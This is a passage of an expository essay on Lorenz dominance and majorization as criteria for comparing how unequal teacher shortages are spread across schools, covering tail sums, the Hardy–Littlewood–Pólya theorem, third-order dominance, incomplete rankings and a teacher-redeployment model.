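# Lorenz Dominance and Majorization as Criteria for Spreading Unequal Deficits

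## How sorted sums and Lorenz curves compare unequal deficits

Lorenz dominance is a test of whether one list of numbers is more evenly spread than another. Economists use it mostly for incomes, but it works equally well for shortfalls. Mathematicians know a close relative of it as majorization. Suppose that four schools are short of teachers and the education office has two ways to reassign staff. One leaves the schools short by 5, 5, 1 and 1 teachers, and the other leaves them short by 6, 2, 2 and 2. Both leave twelve posts empty, so they differ only in how the shortage is distributed.

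The two outcomes are P = (5, 5, 1, 1) and Q = (6, 2, 2, 2). The worst-off school in Q has a larger deficit than any school in P, but P has two schools in serious trouble and Q has only one. Lorenz dominance does not rank this pair, and accounts of fair spreading disagree about such pairs. One account leaves P and Q unranked. Another assigns each deficit a penalty that rises faster than the deficit itself, then adds up the penalties. A third gives a deficit more weight the higher it ranks among the deficits, and a fourth compares the largest deficits before considering any others. All four accept the Lorenz ranking where there is one.

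Indian states face a problem of this kind under the Right to Education Act of 2009, which sets student–teacher ratios for state-run schools and requires the authorities to move teachers out of overstaffed ones. In *Teacher transfers*, Mishra, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) modelled this redeployment and compared possible reassignments only by the deficits that would remain.

### Tail sums

A deficit vector lists the shortfall that an action leaves at each school, so smaller numbers are better. When the entries of a deficit vector x are sorted from largest to smallest, the tail sum Tₖ(x) is the sum of the first k. T₁(x) is therefore the largest deficit, T₂(x) is the sum of the two largest, and the last tail sum is the total. One deficit vector Lorenz-dominates another if none of its tail sums is larger than the other's for the same k, which is the definition that Mishra and colleagues adopt.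 The dominance is strict if at least one tail sum is also smaller.

Sorting ignores which school has which deficit, so the vectors (5, 1, 5, 1) and (5, 5, 1, 1) have the same tail sums and count as the same outcome. Mosler, in *Majorization in Economic Disparity Measures*, traces this to an axiom of anonymity, by which exchanging the positions of two households leaves inequality unchanged. But five missing teachers may do more harm in a village school that needs seven than in a town school that needs seventy. Anyone who wants the comparison to reflect that difference has to adjust the deficits before sorting them, for instance by measuring each as a fraction of that school's target.

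### The Lorenz curve

The Lorenz curve is named after Max Otto Lorenz, who published a short article on measuring the concentration of wealth in 1905, while still a graduate student. With people ordered from poorest to richest, the curve shows the fraction of all wealth owned by each fraction of the population, counting from the poorest. In the formula that Kleiber (2017) gives in *Majorization and the Lorenz order in statistics, applied probability, economics and beyond*, the height of the curve at k/n is the sum of the k smallest entries divided by the sum of all n, with straight lines joining the points. The curve is the diagonal if everyone owns the same amount, and lies below it otherwise. Lorenz drew it with the axes swapped, according to the HET Website, and the name dates from a 1912 textbook by Wilford King.

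The Lorenz curve for deficits orders schools from the smallest deficit to the largest. For the deficit vector (6, 3, 2, 1), the running sums are 1, 3, 6 and 12, so the curve's heights are 1/12, 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The school with the largest deficit has half of the total shortage, as much as the other three combined.

If the k worst schools carry Tₖ of the total shortage D, the remaining n − k schools carry D − Tₖ, so the height of the Lorenz curve at 1 − k/n is 1 − Tₖ/D. Among vectors with the same total, smaller tail sums are therefore equivalent to a higher Lorenz curve. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026), a work on dividing a sum too small to satisfy every claimant, defines Lorenz domination in this bottom-up form and requires equal totals.

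Lorenz dominance and majorization make the same comparison for vectors with equal totals, but the terms can be confusing because the more equal vector Lorenz-dominates the vector that majorizes it. Arnold (2008) recalls in *Majorization* that researchers in separate fields had reinvented many of these concepts, often under new names, before Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin collected the results in a 1979 book. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Majorization ordering* lists several names for this same relation, including the dominance, mixing, natural, Snapper and Ehresmann orderings.

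### One transfer at a time

A single transfer that reduces inequality is a more intuitive starting point than tail sums. The economists Arthur Pigou, in 1912, and Hugh Dalton, in 1920, considered transfers of income from a richer person to a poorer one that do not widen the gap between them. For deficits, a transfer moves part of a larger deficit onto a smaller one under the same condition. In the school example, the teacher moves in the opposite direction to the deficit. If a teacher leaves the school that lacks 3 for the school that lacks 6, the vector changes from (6, 3, 2, 1) to (5, 4, 2, 1), and the gap between the two schools shrinks from 3 to 1.

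The tail sums are 6, 9, 11 and 12 before the move and 5, 9, 11 and 12 after it. Only the first changes, because the move is between the two worst schools, and any group that includes both has the same total shortage as before. Likewise, only one point on the Lorenz curve moves: the three least short schools' share of the total shortage rises from 6/12 to 7/12.

No transfer can raise any tail sum. The sum of the k largest deficits is the largest total shortage that any group of k schools carries. If a group contains both of the schools involved in the transfer, or neither, its shortage does not change. If it contains only the worse-off school, its shortage falls. If it contains only the better-off school, that school's new deficit is still no larger than the worse-off school's old one, so the group's shortage is no larger than it would have been before the transfer with the worse-off school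 in its place. Therefore no group of k schools can exceed the old maximum after the transfer.

All of this takes for granted that a transfer makes things fairer, or at least no less fair, which some critics dispute.

### Why P and Q have no ranking

The tail sums of the two outcomes are as follows.

| Schools counted, worst first | P = (5, 5, 1, 1) | Q = (6, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
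| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |

P has the smaller first tail sum and Q has the smaller second and third, so neither dominates. The least short half of the schools has 2/12 of the shortage in P and 4/12 in Q. The least short three quarters has 7/12 in P and 6/12 in Q. The Lorenz curves cross two thirds of the way along, at a height of 4/9. Since no transfer raises a tail sum, no series of transfers leads from P to Q or from Q to P.

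Crossings can occur with only three schools. Nathanson (2021), in *The Muirhead-Rado inequality, 1 Vector majorization and the permutohedron*, gives the pair (7, 5, 1) and (8, 3, 2). Both total 13, but their tail sums are 7, 12, 13 and 8, 11, 13. Three is the minimum when totals are equal, because with two entries only the first tail sum can differ, so one vector always dominates.

Majorization is therefore a partial order. Some pairs have no ranking, but if x dominates y and y dominates z, then x dominates z. For four schools and twelve vacancies, (3, 3, 3, 3) dominates every other vector, and every vector dominates (12, 0, 0, 0). P and Q lie between these extremes, and neither dominates the other.

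Some vectors improve on both P and Q. Taking the smaller of the two tail sums in each row gives 5, 8, 10 and 12, which are the tail sums of (5, 3, 2, 2). This vector dominates both P and Q, and any other vector that dominates both must dominate it too. It is one transfer away from Q and two from P. The office would need to choose between P and Q only if it could not reach this vector or another that dominates both.

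However, improving one distribution slightly may not make the two comparable. A single transfer turns P into (5, 4, 2, 1), with tail sums 5, 9, 11 and 12. This new distribution strictly dominates P, but neither it nor Q dominates the other.

### The Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya theorem

The argument above connects the two notions of "more equal", one based on tail sums and the other on transfers, in only one direction. The mathematicians G. H. Hardy, J. E. Littlewood and George Pólya proved the other direction in 1929 and in their 1934 book *Inequalities*. According to Mosler, economists took up the result only in the late 1960s, through the work of Serge-Christophe Kolm and Anthony Atkinson.

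Let x and y be two deficit vectors with the same number of entries and the same total. The following conditions are equivalent:

- No tail sum of x is larger than the corresponding tail sum of y.
- A finite chain of transfers, with reordering of entries where needed, turns y into x.
- x = Ay for some doubly stochastic matrix A, that is, a square table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1.
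- g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ) ≤ g(y₁) + … + g(yₙ) for every convex function g.

A convex function is one whose slope never falls. If the function is a penalty for missing teachers, the sixth missing teacher at a school adds at least as much to the penalty as the fifth, and the fifth at least as much as the fourth. *Does the Convex Order Between the Distributions of Linear Functionals* (2025) calls the condition on convex functions a most important characterization of majorization, and for questions of fairness that seems right. It means that when one distribution Lorenz dominates another, everyone who adds up convex penalties agrees on the ranking, however steep or gentle the penalty. The same ranking holds for every Schur-convex score, meaning any function that never falls when a vector becomes more unequal.

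Mosler also interprets dominance in terms of choice under risk, using a person who is equally likely to land in any of the four schools and who assigns a disutility g to each possible deficit. This person is risk-averse exactly when g is convex. Then x dominates y exactly when every such risk-averse person would accept x over y.

The proof shows that each condition implies the next, from tail sums to transfers to averaging to convex functions and back to tail sums. In *Unitarily invariant norms*, a survey of ways to measure the size of matrices, Garcia, Mashreghi and colleagues (2026) build the chain of transfers one entry at a time. For example, the chain might start at y = (6, 3, 2, 1) and end at x = (4, 3, 3, 2), whose tail sums 4, 7, 10 and 12 are no larger than the corresponding sums for y, which are 6, 9, 11 and 12.

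The largest target is 4, which lies between the 6 and the 3. Moving 2 from the 6 to the 3 gives (4, 5, 2, 1), so the first entry now matches its target. The next target is 3, which lies between the 5 and the 2 among the remaining entries. Moving 2 from the 5 to the 2 gives (4, 3, 4, 1). Moving 1 from the second 4 to the 1 then gives (4, 3, 3, 2). With n schools, the method takes at most n − 1 transfers. It does not always find the shortest route. Going through (5, 3, 2, 2) would have taken two transfers instead of three.

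The method never gets stuck, because after each step the unfinished part of y can still reach the unfinished part of x. The running totals of the two unfinished parts show this. Every remaining entry of y before the one that just received a transfer is at least as large as the target just met. That target was the largest, so before the receiving entry the running total of y is at least as large as that of x. From the receiving entry onward, both running totals equal their old values minus the target just met, so the old inequality still holds.

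Transfers lead to averaging because each one replaces two deficits with weighted averages of them. When (6, 3) becomes (5, 4), the first school's new deficit is two thirds of 6 plus one third of 3, and the second's is one third of 6 plus two thirds of 3. Nathanson proves that these weights are unique for any given transfer between two unequal entries. If the weights are put in a table, each row and column adds up to 1, and multiplying several such tables together preserves that property. Each new deficit is a weighted average of old ones because the rows add up to 1. The total stays the same because the columns also add up to 1, which means that each old deficit is fully distributed among the new ones.

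Garrett Birkhoff proved that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which reorder a vector's entries. This implies Richard Radó's theorem that, when x and y have equal totals, x has tail sums no larger than those of y exactly when x is a weighted average of reorderings of y. For example, (5, 4, 2, 1) is two thirds of (6, 3, 2, 1) plus one third of (3, 6, 2, 1). If the two worst schools traded deficits for a third of the year, their average shortages for the year would be 5 and 4.

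For a convex function g, the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. Each xᵢ is a weighted average of the yⱼ, so g(xᵢ) is at most the average of the g(yⱼ) with the same weights. Summing these inequalities over all schools gives Σg(xᵢ) ≤ Σg(yⱼ), because the columns add up to 1 and each g(yⱼ) therefore has total weight 1 on the right.

### Hinge functions

To get from convex functions back to tail sums, we use the simplest convex functions that are not straight lines. For a threshold t, the hinge function max(x − t, 0) is zero up to t and rises one for one beyond it. Summing it over all schools gives the total shortage in excess of t, written Hₜ(x). An official who thinks a school can manage with two teachers missing, and counts only the vacancies beyond that, is using the hinge at t = 2.

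Each of the k largest deficits is at most t plus whatever it has beyond t. Hence

Tₖ(x) ≤ kt + Hₜ(x),

and the two sides are equal when t is the k-th largest deficit in x. Suppose now that Hₜ(x) ≤ Hₜ(y) for every threshold. Choose t to be the k-th largest deficit in y. Then

Tₖ(x) ≤ kt + Hₜ(x) ≤ kt + Hₜ(y) = Tₖ(y),

which is the inequality between tail sums. Since hinge functions are convex, the circle closes.

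Conversely, if the tail sums of x are no larger than those of y, then neither are its hinge sums. When m deficits in x exceed t, Hₜ(x) = Tₘ(x) − mt ≤ Tₘ(y) − mt ≤ Hₜ(y). Comparing tail sums is therefore equivalent to comparing hinge sums, and neither argument requires x and y to have equal totals.

Why should such crude functions be able to stand in for all convex ones? Because a deficit vector has finitely many entries, and on finitely many values any convex function agrees with a straight line plus non-negative multiples of hinges, one hinge for each place where the slope increases. For whole numbers the square is a neat case:

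x² = x + 2·max(x − 1, 0) + 2·max(x − 2, 0) + 2·max(x − 3, 0) + …

With x = 3 this is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. When two vectors have equal totals, the straight-line part contributes the same amount to both, so only the hinges matter in the comparison. *A discrete complement of Lyapunov's inequality and its information theoretic consequences* (2021) contains the corresponding statement that, for two non-negative random variables with the same mean, checking the hinges suffices for all convex functions.

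The hinges rank P and Q differently depending on the threshold. Beyond a threshold of 2, P has an excess shortage of 6 and Q has 4. Beyond 4, each has 2, and beyond 5, P has none and Q has 1. An official prefers Q if their threshold lies between 1 and 4, and P if it lies between 4 and 6. A convex penalty is a weighted mix of these hinges, so its ranking of P and Q depends on the weights. The sum of squares gives every whole-number threshold the same weight and favours Q, which scores 48 against 52 for P.

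### When the totals differ

An education office would seldom compare options with equal totals, since one reassignment may fill ten posts and another nine. Weak majorization compares the tail sums as before but does not require the totals to match, and the definition of Lorenz dominance for deficits already allows for this. A dominating vector therefore never has a larger total or a larger worst deficit. If one option has a lower total but a higher worst deficit than another, neither dominates. This can happen with only two schools, as with (6, 0), whose tail sums are 6 and 6, and (4, 4), whose tail sums are 4 and 8.

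The chain of transfers needs one addition, the outright reduction of a deficit. Garcia and colleagues prove that the tail sums of x are no larger than those of y exactly when there is a vector z such that y majorizes z and every entry of x is at most the corresponding entry of z, so one can get from y to x by first evening out the deficits and then filling posts. For example, let y = (6, 3, 2, 1) and x = (4, 4, 2, 1). The second school has a larger deficit in x, so filling posts alone cannot turn y into x. But transferring one teacher from the second school to the first gives z = (5, 4, 2, 1), and adding one new teacher at the first school then gives x.

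The condition on penalties also changes, so that x Lorenz-dominates y exactly when the summed penalty is no larger for x under every convex increasing function. *Functional inequalities in the framework of Banach spaces* (2024) calls the step from tail sums to penalties the Tomić–Weyl theorem and notes that Pólya derived it from the equal-totals result. Mishra and colleagues state the full equivalence for school deficits and interpret the function as the planner's cost of a deficit.

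The word "increasing" is needed because the straight line no longer drops out when the totals differ. The hinges are already increasing, so they preserve the inequality. A smaller total also preserves it if the line slopes upward, but if the line slopes downward, a smaller total makes the line's contribution larger and the inequality can fail. Garcia and colleagues illustrate the failure with the vectors (−1, −1) and (0, 0) and the absolute value as the convex function. For schools, a deficit of −1 is a surplus of one teacher. The vector (−1, −1) has the smaller tail sums, yet a penalty on the absolute deviation from target is 2 for (−1, −1) and 0 for (0, 0). Treating overstaffing as a fault in its own right is therefore a different problem from reducing shortages.

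Summing sorted entries from the smallest up or from the largest down gives the same ranking when totals are equal, but the two methods can disagree when totals differ. For goods such as income, the usual method is to sum from the smallest entry up and prefer larger sums. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (2026) sorts bundles of goods in this ascending order, also without requiring equal totals. Mosler distinguishes the two methods by the transfers behind them. In a growing transfer, the poorer part of the population always gains in total, wherever one draws the line between poor and rich, and in a shrinking transfer, the richer part always loses in total. When totals differ, the method for goods is wrong for deficits because it treats larger numbers as better.

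### Dividing by the total

The ordinary Lorenz curve can also mislead because its heights are shares of the total shortage. Suppose two schools could be short either (10, 10) or (9, 1) teachers. Under (10, 10), each school has half of the shortage, so the curve is the diagonal of perfect equality. Under (9, 1), the school with the smaller shortage has a tenth of the total, so the curve sags well below the diagonal. The curve therefore ranks (10, 10) as fairer, even though both schools are better off under (9, 1), one by a single teacher and the other by nine.

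An office that followed the Lorenz curve could make the teacher shortage worse. Starting from deficits of (9, 1), it could reach perfect equality by removing eight teachers from the better-staffed school without reassigning them, and each removal would raise the curve.

Subtracting the average instead of dividing by the total does not help, because either adjustment removes the level of the deficits from the comparison and keeps only their pattern. After subtraction, (10, 10) becomes (0, 0) and (9, 1) becomes (4, −4), so (10, 10) again looks more equal. Mosler calls disparity relative if it stays the same when every entry is multiplied by a common factor, and absolute if it stays the same when a common amount is added to every entry.

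Comparing shares is the right approach for some questions, such as whether a tax reduces inequality, because incomes before and after the tax have different totals. Kleiber cites a 1984 theorem that an income tax has this equalizing effect exactly when both the tax rate and after-tax income rise with income. An economist can judge the change in total income separately, but an office dealing with deficits cares about both the size of the total shortage and how it is spread.

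The remedy is to leave the tail sums undivided. Plotted against the number of schools counted, worst first, they form a curve that ends at the total shortage. For deficits, a lower curve is better. The curve for (9, 1) passes through 9 and 10, which puts it below the curve for (10, 10), which passes through 10 and 20.

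## The view that only uncrossed Lorenz curves should be ranked

Tail sums do not rank P = (5, 5, 1, 1) against Q = (6, 2, 2, 2), and some people think the two should be left unranked. In their view, the case for even spreading favours neither, and anyone who prefers one relies on a further judgement about whose relief matters more. They do not claim that P and Q are equally good.

### Atkinson's theorem

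The best argument for ranking only uncrossed Lorenz curves comes from Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*. Suppose many judges compare two income distributions with the same mean, each by adding up people's utilities. The judges may disagree about how quickly extra income loses its value as a person gets richer, so long as its value never rises. Atkinson showed that they all agree on the ranking exactly when the Lorenz curves do not cross. The mathematics is that of the Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya theorem, but Atkinson drew a lesson from it for economists, who had been reporting single indices of inequality without stating the values behind them. Kolm had put forward similar ideas in 1969, and Aaberge (2017) recalls that Atkinson learned of them only after a journal had accepted his article.

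The theorem also guarantees that when the curves cross, there are always two measures that respect transfers but rank the distributions in opposite ways, as Schwartz and Winship report in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*. For deficits, this follows from the equivalence of tail sums and hinge sums, because if the tail sums of two vectors cross, each vector must rank better on at least one hinge sum.

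When Lorenz curves do not cross, agreement on how to rank them extends beyond people who judge distributions by adding up individual utilities. In *Poverty, Inequality and Unemployment*, Amartya Sen gives the example of the Gini coefficient, which equals twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal. It falls with every transfer from richer to poorer, although it is not a sum of separate utilities. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), a guide for students and public servants, treats the transfer principle as the only value judgement needed to rank uncrossed curves.

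Ranking two distributions whose Lorenz curves cross requires more than the transfer principle. Going from Q to P removes one vacancy from the worst school and one from each of two others, and adds three at the remaining school. The transfer principle compares one school's loss with another school's equal gain when their gap does not widen, and no chain of such comparisons links Q to P. Deciding whether the change is an improvement therefore requires a rate of exchange from another source.

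### How often curves cross

Ranking only uncrossed curves can leave most pairs unranked. Schwartz and Winship counted the crossings in income figures that the economist Simon Kuznets had assembled for twelve countries around 1950, which Atkinson had also used. Of the 66 pairs of countries, 50 had curves that crossed, so the Lorenz criterion ranked only 16. Kuznets's figures divide each population into just seven income groups, and a finer division could reveal more crossings but could not remove any. Schwartz and Winship add that the data are not at all unusual in this respect. They suspect that economists overlooked the problem because many believed that incomes were roughly lognormal, and the Lorenz curves of lognormal distributions never cross.

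India and Sweden are one pair of countries whose Lorenz curves cross. The richest twentieth of the population had 33.5% of all income in India and 20.1% in Sweden, but the poorest fifth had 7.8% in India and only 3.2% in Sweden. Atkinson's index of inequality has a parameter for how much the user minds inequality, and an economist who published the index at only one setting would be deciding which of these two countries ranks as more unequal. Schwartz and Winship tabulate it at three settings. At 0.5, India is more unequal, with 0.188 to Sweden's 0.156. At 1, Sweden is slightly more unequal, with 0.303 to India's 0.295, and at 2 the gap widens to 0.540 for Sweden and 0.397 for India.

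Even two surveys of the same population can produce crossed curves. Sen compares two estimates of the distribution of consumption in rural India in 1964–65. The poorest tenth had 3.77% of consumption according to the National Council of Applied Economic Research and 3.48% according to the National Sample Survey, so the council's figures show less inequality at the bottom. But they show more inequality overall as measured by the Gini coefficient, which was 0.32 against 0.29.

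### Transfers among the worse off

Transfer sensitivity, a modest extra assumption, settles some cases in which the curves cross. It holds that a transfer between worse-off schools counts for at least as much as one between better-off schools with the same gap. Suppose four schools have deficits of (6, 4, 3, 1) and the office can move one teacher. Moving one from the school lacking 4 to the school lacking 6 gives (5, 5, 3, 1), while moving one from the school lacking 1 to the school lacking 3 gives (6, 4, 2, 2). Each move closes a gap of two, but the tail sums, 5, 10, 13, 14 and 6, 10, 12, 14, cross. Many people would still rather help the school lacking 6, and transfer sensitivity likewise favours (5, 5, 3, 1).

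Economists formulated the principle for incomes, where the worse off have the smaller numbers. With deficits, the worse off have the larger numbers, so transfers between large deficits should get the extra weight. Using the income formulas unchanged would give more weight to transfers between small deficits and send the teacher to the school that lacks 3.

A convex penalty is transfer-sensitive when the amount added by each further vacancy rises by steps that never shrink as the deficit grows. The sum of squares only just meets this condition, since it gives 60 for both (5, 5, 3, 1) and (6, 4, 2, 2). The sum of cubes gives 278 for the first and 296 for the second. Hinge penalties don't meet the condition, because the amount added by a further vacancy jumps at the threshold and never rises again.

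Atkinson (2008), in *More on the measurement of inequality*, an article that he had written in 1973, used this idea to compare distributions whose Lorenz curves cross. The technical name is third-order dominance. To apply it to deficits with equal totals, take each school's excess over a threshold t, square it and add up the squares:

Sₜ(x) = max(x₁ − t, 0)² + … + max(xₙ − t, 0)².

Sₜ is the sum of the squared amounts by which deficits exceed a threshold t. One vector third-order dominates another if its Sₜ is no larger at every threshold from zero upward and its total deficit is no larger. The amounts are squared because integrating the hinge sums from the highest threshold down to t gives half of Sₜ. Checking these conditions is enough to compare the vectors under all transfer-sensitive penalties, just as checking hinge sums is enough for all convex ones.

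The table compares P and Q with R = (5, 4, 2, 1), the vector that a single transfer produces from P.

| Threshold t | P = (5, 5, 1, 1) | Q = (6, 2, 2, 2) | R = (5, 4, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 48 | 46 |
| 1 | 32 | 28 | 26 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

P and Q are still unranked. But R is now better than Q at every threshold, including those between whole numbers, although Lorenz dominance does not rank the two. Compared with Q, R removes one school's sixth vacancy and another school's second, and adds a third and a fourth vacancy elsewhere. Replacing a sixth vacancy with a fourth reduces the total harm, and replacing a second with a third increases it. Under transfer sensitivity, the reduction is at least as large as the increase, because the reduction spans two steps high on the scale and the increase spans only one step lower down.

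An official who counts only the vacancies beyond two at each school would rank Q above R, since R has five of these and Q has four. Third-order dominance ranks R above Q only because it excludes that official's penalty. This supports those who would stop at the Lorenz ranking, since going further requires an extra assumption, although it is a mild one that many will accept.

Third-order dominance also leaves many crossed pairs unranked. When the tail sums of two vectors with equal totals cross only once, the vector with the smaller worst deficits third-order dominates the other exactly when its sum of squares is no larger. For incomes, the corresponding test is whether the country with the higher curve at the poor end has a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) no larger than the other's. Of the 50 crossed pairs in Kuznets's data, 46 cross exactly once, and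 only eight of those pass the test by the coefficients that Schwartz and Winship print.

Other economists have proposed further rankings between the Lorenz ranking and a complete one. Aaberge and Mogstad (2010), in *Robust Inequality Comparisons*, use two sequences of progressively weaker criteria to rank Lorenz curves that intersect. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, are motivated by problems such as climate policy and pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. They keep the transfer principle but do not require every pair to be ranked, and they build on the idea that one option ranks above another only when every welfare function in a set ranks it higher. A smaller set ranks more pairs but leaves out more people's views about inequality.

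### Keeping every undominated option

Someone who accepts only the partial order can still narrow a choice. The office discards every option that another available option strictly dominates and keeps the rest. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, meaning that no other option is better. If P and Q are the only two available, both are maximal and neither is optimal. Sen argues that good reasoning about a choice can end with a maximal option.

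Counting unranked pairs makes the Lorenz ranking look weaker than it is for this purpose. Suppose the options were Kuznets's twelve distributions. Only 16 of the 66 pairs can be ranked, but Great Britain's curve lies above those of the Netherlands, West Germany, Barbados, Ceylon and Mexico, which eliminates those five. The curves of the remaining seven all cross one another. Third-order dominance would also eliminate Denmark, Sweden and the United States, leaving Great Britain, Italy, Puerto Rico and India. The United States would be eliminated narrowly, with a coefficient of variation of 0.847 against Great Britain's 0.845.

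When several options remain unranked, someone still has to choose among them. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) describes a division of labour in which a planner computes the set of possibly best options and the person affected picks from it. Its example is a seriously ill patient who must weigh the chance of a cure against side effects. Few patients could write down an exact formula for that trade-off in advance, but they may well be able to choose between treatments that a doctor lays out.

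### How large the set can grow

This procedure works well with seven survivors but would be useless with a million. Perny, Weng and colleagues (2013) showed in *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* that the number of survivors can grow exponentially. A Markov decision process models planning in which each action brings a reward and affects which situation the planner faces next. The multi-objective version keeps a separate reward for each objective, for instance one for each person the plan affects.

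Perny and colleagues begin with a planner who makes N two-way choices for two people. The choices can divide a fixed total of 2ᴺ − 1 between the two people in any whole-number way, so there are 2ᴺ possible outcomes, and none is better for one person without being worse for the other. Lorenz dominance eliminates all but two of them, the most even split and its mirror image. In a modified version of the problem, the person who has less gains one unit only when the person who has more loses two. Each such step raises the smaller reward but lowers the total, so no outcome Lorenz-dominates another and none is eliminated.

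The same thing can happen to the education office. Suppose two schools lack 30 and 0 teachers, and each post filled at the short school opens two vacancies at the other. The office has three separate yes-or-no decisions to make, which would fill 1, 2 and 4 posts if approved. The eight combinations run from (30, 0) to (23, 14). As more posts are filled, the largest deficit falls from 30 to 23 while the total rises from 30 to 37, so all eight are undominated. If the initial deficits are large enough, each further decision that would fill twice as many posts as the last doubles the number of undominated combinations.

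Perny and colleagues approximate the full set of undominated outcomes with a short list. Each undominated outcome has a counterpart on the list whose Lorenz sums are within a chosen percentage of its own. When the number of objectives is fixed, a list of manageable length always exists, because one outcome can represent all others whose sums are proportionally close to its own. In a 30-stage version of the difficult problem, the full set has 2³⁰ members by their count, or about a billion, but four are enough for a tolerance of 5%, and two for 10%. This makes the computation manageable, at least where small differences in the sums do not matter, but it gives the office no basis for choosing among the four.

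Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2026) later applied the idea to learned plans in *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*. They trained neural networks to lay out a public transport line in Xi'an and in Amsterdam, on grids of 841 and 1,645 cells. They sorted the cells into two to ten groups by average house price and scored each line by the share of each group's travel demand it served. Their method, Lorenz Conditioned Networks, learns by imitating the best lines found so far, judged by how close they are to the lines that no other line Lorenz-dominates. An older method, Pareto Conditioned Networks, uses a more permissive standard, which rules out a line only if another serves every group at least as well and some group better.

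In Xi'an, the older method ended training with fewer than ten lines for up to three groups but more than sixty for ten groups, while the basic Lorenz method stayed below ten throughout. The Lorenz method also scored higher for every number of groups on total service multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, which is not very surprising because that measure respects Lorenz dominance. With more than four groups, it also won on hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible outcomes a set of plans covers. This result is more telling because hypervolume ignores fairness. The short lists are only what training found and do not show that the true undominated sets are small. One variant of the Lorenz method ended with nearly as many lines as the older method when there were many groups.

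Michailidis and colleagues were not satisfied with the undominated set either. Rewards of (8, 0) and (3, 4) are both undominated, because the first has the larger total and the second has the larger minimum. If the target were 8 for each group, the deficits would be (0, 8) and (5, 4), with tail sums of (8, 8) and (5, 9). The researchers considered (8, 0) too unfair to be worth imitating, so two variants of their method steer towards a fixed point, which is either an equal division of the largest total found so far or the average of the undominated outcomes. This may be a sensible way to train a network, but Lorenz dominance alone does not justify it.

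### Acting without a ranking

The obvious objection is that choosing either P or Q seems to rank them after all, and the office must choose because it has to post one staffing list before term begins.

Sen replies that choosing an option does not commit anyone to a claim about its value. In Sen's example, Ashraf can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Even after thinking as hard as possible, Ashraf may conclude that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Ashraf can still reasonably carry out either one, and would be wrong to carry out neither. Sen similarly interprets Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks, as unable to tell which stack was better rather than as thinking them equally good. On this reading, the donkey died because it insisted on the best when either would have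 done.

Treating unranked options as ties also leads to a contradiction. If P and Q were equally good, any improvement on P would be better than Q. But R improves on P by a transfer, and Lorenz dominance still does not rank R above Q. If P were as good as Q, and Q as good as R, then P would be as good as R, but R strictly dominates P.

Sen distinguishes incompleteness that more information or time could resolve, as when the office does not yet know how many teachers will retire, from incompleteness that would remain after any amount of reflection. Sen argues that anyone who insists that every pair must have a ranking has to justify that claim. Saying that a complete ranking would make decisions easier does not justify it, because the dispute is about whether decisions need one.

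This reply works for a single choice, but a series of choices is harder. Suppose the office has chosen R and can then switch to Q. Lorenz dominance does not rank the two, so the switch is permissible. A later switch from Q to P is permissible for the same reason. But every one of P's tail sums is at least as large as R's, and the second is strictly larger. Two permissible switches have therefore left the shortage less evenly spread, with nothing gained in return. The office can avoid this by keeping track of the options it has given up and refusing any new option that one of them dominates. Whether it may pick freely then depends on its earlier choices as well as on the options now available.

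Letting officials pick freely also leaves room for favouritism. Lorenz dominance ignores which school has which deficit, so an official could pick P to spare a relative's school without violating the criterion. A lottery would prevent this, as would a tie-breaking rule that the office announces in advance, such as moving as few teachers as possible. Neither would require the office to say that P is fairer than Q.

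## When one option Lorenz-dominates all the others

If one available option Lorenz-dominates all the others, all four accounts lead to the same choice. The office needs a tie-breaking rule only when several undominated options leave different deficits.

Mishra and colleagues prove that every teacher redeployment problem that fits their model has an option that Lorenz-dominates all the others, however many schools and teachers are involved.

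### The teacher-transfer model

In the model, every school has either a surplus of teachers or a deficit, and only teachers at surplus schools can move. Each of them has a list of acceptable deficit schools, which may reflect where the teacher is willing to work or which posts the teacher is qualified to fill. A feasible transfer obeys three rules:

- No teacher moves to a school that is not on their list.
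- No surplus school loses more teachers than its surplus.
- No deficit school gains more teachers than its deficit.

The office also cannot split a teacher between schools. Mishra and colleagues consider their focus on the remaining deficits broadly in line with the transfer policies the state of Haryana published in 2016 and 2023.

Filling as many posts as possible is not enough for dominance. In one example from the paper, three schools lack 1, 3 and 2 teachers, and two other schools can spare one teacher each. Sending one teacher to the first school and one to the second leaves (0, 2, 2). Sending both to the second school leaves (1, 1, 2). Both plans fill two posts, the maximum, but the first has tail sums 2, 4, 4 and the second has 2, 3, 4. The second plan dominates the first and every other feasible plan.

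The existence theorem extends this to any combination of lists, surpluses and deficits. The same plan can therefore be acceptable to planners who want to fill the most posts, to keep the worst deficits as low as possible, or to minimize some increasing convex cost.

### Starting with the worst-off group

The proof begins with an algorithm that Nimrod Megiddo published in 1974 for network flows. Bhaskar Dutta and Debraj Ray used it in 1989 to divide gains among the members of a coalition. The algorithm allows fractions of a teacher, which a later step removes.

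For any group B of deficit schools, let v(B) be the largest number of teachers the group could receive if the office ignored all other schools. Subtracting v(B) from the group's total deficit gives w(B), the deficit that the group cannot avoid. The algorithm finds the group with the highest unavoidable deficit per school and assigns that average to each school in it. Then, for each group of the remaining schools, it computes how much the unavoidable deficit would rise if the group joined the schools already settled, and divides the rise by the number of schools joining. It assigns the highest result to each school in the group that produced it, and repeats this step until no schools remain.

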